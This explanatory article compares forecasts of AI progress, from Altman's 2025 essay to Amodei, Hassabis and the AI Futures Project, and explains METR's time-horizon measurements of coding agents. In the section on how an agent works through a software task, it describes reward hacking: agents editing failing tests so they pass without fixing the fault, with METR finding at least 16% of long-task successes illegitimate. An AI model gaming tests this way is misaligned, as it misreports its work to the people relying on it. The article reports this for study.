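# Forecasts of AI progress from cognitive work to new ideas to physical action

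## What Altman forecast in June 2025, and what the words mean

Many forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, follow the same order. AI first does desk work such as programming, then comes up with new ideas, and finally handles physical objects through robots. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an essay on his blog called *The Gentle Singularity* that forecast these steps for 2025, 2026 and 2027 respectively. Other forecasters give different dates for similar steps, and some roboticists dispute the robotics forecast.

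The "singularity" in the title is an old name for the point when technology improves so fast that nobody can predict what comes after. Altman thinks this has already begun, and he calls it "gentle" because he expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". He gives his dates in a single paragraph and doesn't define any of the terms in it.

### The three sentences

Altman writes that "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work." An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. To fix a bug, a coding agent will search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and try something else. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. Most strong agents run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. When Altman wrote, OpenAI's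 was o3.

Altman is a little less sure about 2026, which he says "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." He says 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real ..."

So his confidence drops from "has seen" to "will likely" to "may". The sentence about 2025 is hardly a forecast, since the year was almost half over and Altman was describing products that people already used. Taken literally, the "may" in the sentence about 2027 is compatible with any outcome, including a year without one useful robot, so anyone who wants to score that forecast has to assign the word a probability first.

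Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long and mostly critical reply in his newsletter, called this "a bold prediction", but added that how bold it is depends on the "may" and on what "novel insights" and "tasks in the real world" mean. That seems right, and the meanings of those two phrases matter more than the "may".

### Why one step should lead to the next

Altman doesn't argue for the dates, but he describes several feedback loops that would explain the order, and he gives most weight to AI research itself. AI tools help researchers find better algorithms, and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware. These produce better AI, which helps the researchers more. If people could do ten years of research in one year, or in a month, progress would look very different. He concedes that this is not yet a system rewriting its own code without people, and calls it "a larval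 version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the usual term for AI that builds better AI. On this picture, the step from cognitive work to new ideas is short, because an agent that can program can also run experiments, and some of what it finds will presumably be new.

Altman's evidence that the loop has started is thin, because it rests on some scientists' own reports that AI makes them two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether their wages shouldn't then have doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz, who reprints the exchange, put the question to an OpenAI model, which listed reasons why pay lags output by years, including contracts that are slow to change. That is a fair answer to Hanson, but it doesn't confirm the scientists' estimates.

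There is also a financial loop, in which revenue from AI products pays for data centers that run stronger AI. Robots would extend this loop into the physical economy. Altman supposes that people have to make the first million humanoid robots (with a torso, two arms with hands, and usually legs) "the old-fashioned way". If those robots can then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, they can build more robots, which can build chip plants and data centers. As machines take over that construction, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

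The million robots in this passage have to do far more than the robots in the forecast for 2027. A robot that loads a dishwasher is doing a task in the real world, but it couldn't help run a copper mine. Altman gives no date for robots that build other robots, writing only that they "aren't that far off". Mowshowitz still read the essay as predicting that self-improving AI and a parallel robot economy would start in about 2028. His reading is understandable, because the passage on robots would matter little if such robots were decades away, but Altman never commits to that timetable.

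### What the words leave open

"Real cognitive work" could describe an agent that writes a working program after a person has explained the task, corrected the agent twice and checked the result, or one that runs a project alone for a week. Altman doesn't specify how long the task is, how often the agent succeeds or how much help it gets, so two people who disagree about whether agents "arrived" in 2025 may only be making different assumptions about these.

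"Novel insights" covers an even wider range, from any small result that nobody had written down before to a discovery that changes a field. Altman's later remarks narrow it somewhat. In September 2025, he told the German newspaper Die Welt that "in another couple of years" AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own, and that he would be inclined to call this superintelligence (reported in Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That points to around 2027, so the insights he expected for 2026 were lesser ones that would be new but within reach of a good human scientist.

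An unreleased OpenAI system later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman had not expected this so soon. He probably had smaller results in mind when he wrote "likely".

The sentence about robots has a more basic problem, because read literally, it had come true long before Altman wrote it. Factory arms had welded car bodies for half a century, robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale for more than twenty years, and by 2025 driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. All of these are robots that do tasks in the real world. For the sentence to be a forecast, it has to be about some other kind of robot, most naturally a general-purpose one.

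A general-purpose robot differs from a single-purpose one in the range of things it can do without new engineering. A welding arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed, on parts that arrive in the same position every time. A driverless taxi can handle open streets, but it only drives, and it does that by avoiding contact with anything around it. A general-purpose robot would carry out an instruction it had not been given before, in a room it had not seen.

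Most of the difficulty is in the robot policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. To pick up a mug, a robot has to recognize it, find the handle, judge the grip and apply enough force to lift it without spilling the coffee. A general-purpose robot must also use the same policy to deal with a wet plate, a zip and a door that sticks.

General-purpose and humanoid are separate properties, though people often confuse them. A humanoid that repeats one motion at one workstation is a special-purpose machine, while a pair of arms on a wheeled base could be general-purpose. Altman wrote "robots" in the sentence about 2027 and used "humanoid" only in the passage about the supply chain, so a capable robot of any shape would count toward the forecast.

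### Demonstrated, dependable, in wide use

Even with "general-purpose" added, "arrival" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse because people say "AI can do X" for all of them.

*Demonstrated* means a system has done a task at least once, under stated conditions. *Dependable* means it does the task nearly every time, without help. *In wide use* means systems do the task routinely across the economy.

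Suppose the task is clearing a kitchen table after dinner. A robot can demonstrate this by clearing one table, perhaps in a kitchen where it has practiced, perhaps on the ninth take. That is a real achievement if the company states the conditions, and it could easily happen in 2027. To do the task dependably, the same robot has to handle unfamiliar kitchens, children's cups and a cat, with nobody standing by to help. A robot that handles 95 out of 100 glasses correctly can look excellent on film, but in a household that uses 40 glasses a day, it would mishandle about two of them daily.

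Wide use of a robot depends on more than its skill. It has to cost less than the alternative, factories have to produce it in large numbers, and somebody has to repair it and take responsibility for any damage it causes. Years can pass between one of these stages and the next, and a technology can stall at any of them.

Altman's sentence about 2027 is modest if it means that robots will be demonstrated, and bold if it means that they will be dependable. It would be extraordinary if it meant wide use, since general-purpose robots would have to be in ordinary workplaces within about two and a half years of the essay. He doesn't say which he meant. The essay describes robots running mines and factories, which would require large numbers of robots that are at least dependable, but "may" and the mild word "tasks" fit a demonstration better.

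### Altman's later dates for robots

In the essay, Altman wrote about robots in general and did not mention OpenAI building any. OpenAI had previously trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, in a project called Dactyl, and later applied the same technology to a Rubik's cube. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* that the company closed its robotics division in 2020, partly because it thought it could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster without robots. AGI is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.

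OpenAI has since reversed that decision. HopNews' *Humanoid Robots Are Coming Sooner Than Expected* (2026) reports that Altman announced on X on May 31, 2026, that the company was hiring robotics engineers. The new team grew out of OpenAI's research on simulating the world, which the makers of its video app, Sora, had also joined. According to The Decoder, the team's robots are meant to help specialists build infrastructure in the near term. The long-term aim is a personal robot for everyone.

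Two months later, in the July 28, 2026 episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, Altman said he expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's release within two to three years, between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Long's *Altman Looks Back on OpenAI's Hardest Year*, a Chinese report with a transcript, explains that he meant ordinary people typing in an instruction and seeing a robot carry it out, rather than watching a video of a robot dog. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's Best 12 Months Start Now* sums up the test as "try it yourself".

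This is a harder test than a demonstration, because strangers choose the tasks and the company can't show only its best attempt. A system could still pass it without being dependable. ChatGPT impressed its early users even though it gave them many wrong answers.

In the same conversation, Altman called AGI very close but said models still could not keep learning as they worked or complete complex physical tasks on their own. By that standard, AGI includes physical skill, which other people leave out. In September, Fortune's interviewer proposed that AGI means outperforming humans at most economically viable work. Altman agreed, but added that definitions vary widely and that arguing over them can hide how much is happening. By then, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had said "Welcome to the AGI era" about the company's new model, Astra.

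Altman committed OpenAI to hardware in late August. Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* traces the commitment to an interview with the journalist Alex Heath that TIME ran on August 26. humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* quotes Altman as saying, "We will definitely do a humanoid," with "other form factors" to follow. OpenAI had not disclosed a prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner.

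Altman's reason for giving the robot a human shape is that people built doors, keyboards and tools to fit their own bodies. *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reports that he considers the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body. OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that the body will still require many workers. The company is designing its own actuators, which move a robot's joints, and recruiting for volume manufacturing.

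Fortune's editor-in-chief interviewed Altman on September 11, 2026, for Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an impressive demonstration in 2027, the year he had named in his essay, but that robots out on the streets would take several more years. Ifeng's *OpenAI to Develop Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports the remark in Chinese. Some coverage overstated it; Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) presented his expectation as a scheduled event.

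Altman still names 2027, but his forecast for that year has become narrower and more definite. In June 2025 he wrote that working robots, from any maker, might arrive then. In September 2026 he forecast a demonstration by his own company. The 2025 essay also noted that robots were "not yet walking the streets", and fifteen months later he expected them there several years after 2027, which means about 2030 or later. On the July podcast he again said he wanted robots to automate the production of power, chips and the rest of the supply chain.

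The essay's wording allows either reading, and Altman hasn't said which he meant. If he meant that robots would be demonstrated in 2027, he has kept to his date, and his statements fit a sequence of a demonstration that year, a public trial in 2028 or 2029, and robots in the street some years later. If he meant dependable robots, as Mowshowitz seems to have assumed when he wrote of "robots by 2028", his forecast has slipped by at least a year.

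In 2025 Altman was forecasting what others might build, but now he can bring about one version of the forecast himself, with OpenAI choosing the time and terms. The company also plans to go public, in 2027 at the earliest, which gives it another reason to want an impressive robot that year. OpenAI has not said what the demonstration will show, what the robot looks like or when outsiders will be able to examine it. A demonstration in which visitors set the tasks would be much better evidence than a polished film, which would satisfy only the weakest reading of the 2025 sentence.

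## How other forecasters order and date the same steps

Altman's order, from desk work to new ideas to robots, combines two independent claims. The first is that programming is easier for AI than discovery, and discovery is easier than handling objects, so the abilities arrive in that order. The second is that AI that can program and do research speeds up all later work, including work on robots. If only the first is true, useful robots might arrive thirty years after AI starts making discoveries. The second could be true even if robots learn to fold laundry before any AI has an important new idea.

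Forecasters who give similar dates often disagree about these claims, and about whether AGI has to include any physical skill.

### Two sequences without firm dates

OpenAI showed employees its own five-level scale on July 9, 2024, a year before Altman's essay, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels: chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organizations, which do the work of a whole organization. In PYMNTS' more demanding descriptions, a reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI placed itself at the first level, close to the second.

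Altman's predictions for 2025 and 2026 correspond to levels three and four, though he dropped the requirement that an agent work for days. The scale ends with AI running an organization, while Altman's essay ends with robots. None of the five levels requires physical action, so a system at the top level could presumably run a software company, but it could run a hospital only if people or robots did the nursing.

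That fits poorly with OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which Goldman (2024) quotes in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Much valuable work is physical. Whether most economically valuable work can be done at a desk depends on the country and on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages. The scale also ranks its levels only by difficulty, and includes no dates or argument that one level produces the next.

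Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described four waves of AI in his keynote at the CES electronics show in January 2025: perception AI, which recognizes speech and images; generative AI, which produces text and pictures; agentic AI; and physical AI, meaning self-driving cars and general-purpose robots. He has no separate stage for invention, so physical AI comes directly after agentic AI.

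Huang expects the last wave because he thinks the method behind language models will also work for robots. A language model takes in a question as a string of tokens (small pieces of text) and produces an answer as more tokens. Huang suggested giving such a model a request to fetch a box and training it to produce tokens that stand for movements. On this account, robots need the same kind of model and a large supply of movement data, which is much harder to get than text, but they don't need AI to become a great scientist first. Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that would train and run these robots, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots would be widely used in factories in less than five years. That is a stronger claim than any dated prediction Altman has made about robots.

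### AI research first, everything else afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, relies most heavily on causes. It defines the first two of its three main milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. With an Automated Coder, the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and the group also describes it as able to automate all white-collar work.

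The group's dates moved much earlier in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

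The change was mainly due to an investigation by METR, which evaluates frontier models, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI, so that 17 months of progress would take ten. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speedup by November was under 4%.

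They then extended the trend in several ways. Extrapolating "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027. Extrapolating staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, gave a median of February 2027. This is earlier than the other dates because the model also includes the further speedup from automation still to come.

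These results agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look, since several extend recent trends at a single company. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, much of the case for 2027 would disappear. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion. They also couldn't determine why their earlier model had missed the acceleration, which makes the revised one harder to trust.

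The estimate has other support, though. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

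The step from automated research to everything else is more speculative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects recursive self-improvement to lead quickly from there to systems that can do all digital tasks. He thinks the new dates move in the right direction, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He lists the time until an AI has some ability separately from the time until it affects the physical world.

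The November update has no separate milestone for robots. In *AI 2027*, robots multiply after superintelligence arrives, because superintelligent AI designs them and organizes their production. Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect something like this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation published by Patel (2026). He expects AI's present limitations, such as its need for enormous amounts of data, to "melt away relatively quickly" once research is automated. A robot that could learn a task from a few attempts would be much easier to put to work than one that needs thousands of recorded examples, but nobody has yet found a method that makes this possible.

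Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the other side in that conversation and rejects the strong version of the causal claim. He doubts there will be a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself many times over using a fixed stock of computer chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

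But Erdil is optimistic about simple robots, even though he is one of the more cautious people about a runaway loop in AI research. He expects AI to control robots that fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed by 2027. If he is right, robots will start doing useful tasks thirteen years before AI can do everything, and easy physical tasks will come well before hard mental ones. That would mean Altman's three steps overlap for more than a decade.

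### How far intelligence can hurry the physical world

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also believes in the loop, but he has written more than most about what would hold it back. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve the world, he defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. He calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

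To estimate what such a country could get done, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. A factory with plenty of workers and too few machines gains little from hiring another worker, and extra intelligence likewise helps less when something else is in short supply. The limits he lists include missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits that restrict what people may do, the laws of physics, and the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to divide and clinical trials must wait for patients' results. Intelligence can get around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing one experiment that replaces ten. He therefore expects biology to advance about ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress take five to ten.

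Amodei's tenfold speedup is a guess about biology, but it also bears on robots. A tenfold speedup would be extraordinary, though far slower than the instant transformation that people sometimes associate with superintelligence. If dependable household robots would take 30 years at the ordinary pace, a tenfold speedup from 2028 would deliver them in about 2031. A threefold speedup would deliver them in 2038. That slower pace is easy to imagine, because factories have to be built and parts have to wear out before anyone learns how long they last.

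Amodei applied the same thinking to AI research in a January 2026 conversation with Demis Hassabis at Davos, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He thought that AI might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. But he said AI can't speed up every part of AI development, because companies still have to manufacture chips and wait for models to train. He guessed that AI would be better than humans at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer, and found it hard to see how it could take more than a few years. "Everything" most likely means everything his bodiless powerful AI could do, since he based the date on progress in coding and research and said nothing about robots.

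### Whether AGI needs a body

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described the same basic plan since he founded the company. He told investors in 2010 that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it "to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He has explained in more detail how difficult the steps are, and his account differs from Altman's.

At Davos, Hassabis said he thinks coding and mathematics are being automated first because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs or a proof holds. A predicted chemical compound may need a laboratory test, which takes longer. He said that coming up with the right question or theory is harder still, and thought AI might lack one or two ingredients for it. He also said that he counts working robots as part of AGI, and that having hardware in the loop might limit how fast AI can improve itself. In May, according to Semafor,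 he added that AGI would have to understand the physical world, and that models that generate video could be the key to general-purpose robots.

He also expected a breakthrough in robots' "physical intelligence" in 18 months to two years, or between mid-2027 and early 2028, according to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of a Bloomberg interview from January 2026. He said one obstacle is that robots must learn to be more robust from less data, and artificial training data is much harder to generate for the physical world than for the digital one.

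He has moved his date for AGI earlier over the year. In January he gave it a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and the same week Fortune (2026) reported his view that current systems were "nowhere near" it. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. He had said three to five years as recently as June, according to The Paper's *From "Three to Five Years" to "Two to Three Years"* (2026), a Chinese report on that interview.

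Together, these dates reverse the end of Altman's sequence. Hassabis expects the breakthrough in robotics before AGI, and he expects the deepest kind of scientific creativity to be among the last things to arrive. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", which requires an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 to work out general relativity. An AI that found many useful but smaller results would satisfy Altman's sentence about 2026 but fail this test. It is unclear whether Hassabis still includes robots in AGI, because in October he defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and, in The Paper's account, did not mention robots.

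Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives an earlier date for an easier milestone. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports the estimate, which Legg called provisional. By minimal AGI he means an agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. It wouldn't have to discover general relativity, since most people can't, or do physical tasks. Legg and Hassabis may disagree very little about how fast AI is improving, since their definitions alone could account for a gap of a year or two.

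### What researchers said when asked in two ways

Researchers who answer surveys have given much later dates than the heads of AI companies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. They gave an even chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which it called full automation of labor.

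A gap of 69 years is very strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them.

The most likely explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. That draws attention to physical work and difficult cases. "Machine intelligence" suggests a computer that thinks, even though "every task" includes plumbing. If so, part of the gap reflects how much longer people expect physical work to take to automate once they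 remember to include it. We can't tell how large that part is, because the list also included intellectual jobs, such as AI researcher.

The exact years deserve little weight now, because the forecasts were unstable and predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

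Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy, has asked about general AI both with and without a body. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires only abilities that a system can show on a computer. The stricter question adds a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, along with harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. Forecasters there have generally expected the stricter milestone some years later, because of both the robot and the harder tests.

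The table shows the forecasts side by side. Where a forecaster gave a span such as "two to three years", the date is counted from when they spoke.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Physical skill required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang (March 2025) | Humanoid robots in wide use in factories | Before about March 2030 | Yes |
| Amodei (January 2026) | AI better than humans at everything | 2027 to early 2028, perhaps a little later | Probably not |
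| Hassabis (January 2026) | Breakthrough in physical intelligence | Mid-2027 to early 2028 | Yes |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Yes, if he still defines it as he did in January |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No |
| Mowshowitz (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No |
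| Legg (November 2026) | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | No |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed | By 2027 | Yes |
| Erdil (November 2026) | Full automation | Median 2040 | Probably |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (2023) | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 | Yes, read literally |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues (2023) | Full automation of labor | 50% by 2116 | Yes |

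### Whether the robot dates follow the others

If automated research brings robots, forecasters who learn that it will arrive a year or two sooner should also move their robot dates forward, but if robots are simply harder, those dates can stay the same.

In 2026, forecasters quickly moved up their dates for mental work. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than the date Kokotajlo gave in April for an Automated Coder, a less advanced system. Hassabis has moved his AGI estimate up by at least a year since June. Altman did not move up his dates for robots.

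Altman's remarks suggest that he doesn't expect automated research to speed up robots much in the next few years, whatever he thinks about the 2030s. They are weak evidence because they come from one person, and he may have learned things about hardware since his company began to build it. Forecasters who do expect such a speedup should estimate the delay between an AI that can do any desk job and a robot that can do most manual jobs. Lifland and colleagues date the Superhuman AI Researcher to within months but give no figure for that delay.

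## Has AI begun to do cognitive work on its own?

When Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents could do "real cognitive work", OpenAI's o3 could finish about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person nearly two hours. By November 2026, the best models could do the same for tasks that take a working week. Both figures are "time horizons", a measure invented by METR, and much of the argument about how fast AI is improving depends on them. But they measure performance on test tasks, and agents do considerably worse on the jobs people give them.

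### How an agent works through a software task

Suppose an online shop sends customers in Tokyo reports with yesterday's date, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, an ordinary program that connects the model to its tools. The model can only write text, and the scaffold carries out some of that text as commands, such as opening a file or running a test.

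The scaffold starts by giving the model the engineer's request and a list of tools. The model writes a short plan, then a command to search the code for where the report gets its date. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model reads all of this, opens a likely file and finds that the report uses London time. Before changing anything, a careful agent writes a small test that reproduces the fault, so it can check its fix later. Then it edits the file and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but an old one now fails because the billing code relied on London time. The agent reads the error message, undoes part of its edit and converts the date only in the report. All the tests now pass, so it writes a summary and stops.

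This works because the agent reads the results. If it had a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each of 50 steps and never noticed one, it would finish only about 60% of its tasks. But when it sees a failed test, it can go back and try again.

The agent gets no such help with mistakes that produce no error message. Perhaps the accountant needs London dates for tax reasons, an unwritten rule that everyone in the office knows. The agent might also edit the failing test until it passes, without fixing the fault. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended work. It is common enough to distort measurements. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a May 2026 METR report reviewed runs on test tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

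### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how hard each task is by how long it takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them mostly the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, so one hour and four hours would average to two hours. Each agent attempts every task six times.

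METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

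METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026 makes a convenient example. Metavert gives the values as about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%, both with wide margins of error. A curve with h = 12 hours and β = 2/3 fits both. For a task of 1.5 hours, t/h is 1/8. Raising that to the power 2/3 gives 1/4, and 1 divided by 1¼ is 80%. The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

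| Time a person needs | (t/h)^β | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 44 seconds | 1/99 | 99% |
| 11 minutes | 1/16 | 94% |
| 1.5 hours | 1/4 | 80% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 96 hours | 4 | 20% |

The 44-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the table shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. The same agent has a horizon of a day and a half of office work at one success rate and an hour and a half at a higher one.

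The horizon has grown extremely fast. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). According to The Information's account of them, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original doubling time was about seven months.

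METR has found that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If the eightfold gap between them stays constant, the 80% horizon trails by three doublings, or about eleven months. So if the best agents complete a task half the time this year, they should complete it 80% of the time next autumn.

### What a horizon of a week does not mean

An agent with a horizon of a week usually works for much less than a week, because it finishes tasks several times faster than a person would, if it finishes them at all. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

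The people in METR's comparison are also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who knew the code would often need much less time, so a week-long horizon may correspond to only a day or two of an experienced employee's work.

The measurements also have statistical problems, especially for long tasks. METR's task set for most of 2026 had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the times for the rest and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty about the human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too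 short.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equally large step. Fithian reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than increasing it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since 2025, which took place above thirty minutes.

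The most serious limitation is the choice of tasks. Nearly all are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or computer security, with answers that a program can check. METR has found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result. In the November update, models did even worse on tasks that require research judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

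### How much of their own work AI companies hand over

AI companies have published figures on their own staff's work, which is messier than METR's tasks. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. The figure was 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

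This is a share of the code, not of the work. If an engineer explains a change in detail, rejects two attempts and accepts the third, Claude has still written the code. Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line. They also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Yet writing code was evidently not the main limit on the company's research, which its August risk report said was significantly faster with AI but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

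Anthropic's other estimate comes closer to measuring work that AI does on its own. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic had its own models rate how far Claude had led. Using models makes it possible to rate a great deal of work, but a model could easily overrate another model's part in it or miss a decision that people made in conversation. Even if 26% is twice the true share, the rise in six months is very large, provided that the models rated both months by the same standard.

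Outsiders can't check much of this. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation that led forecasters to move their dates, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but wasn't certain.

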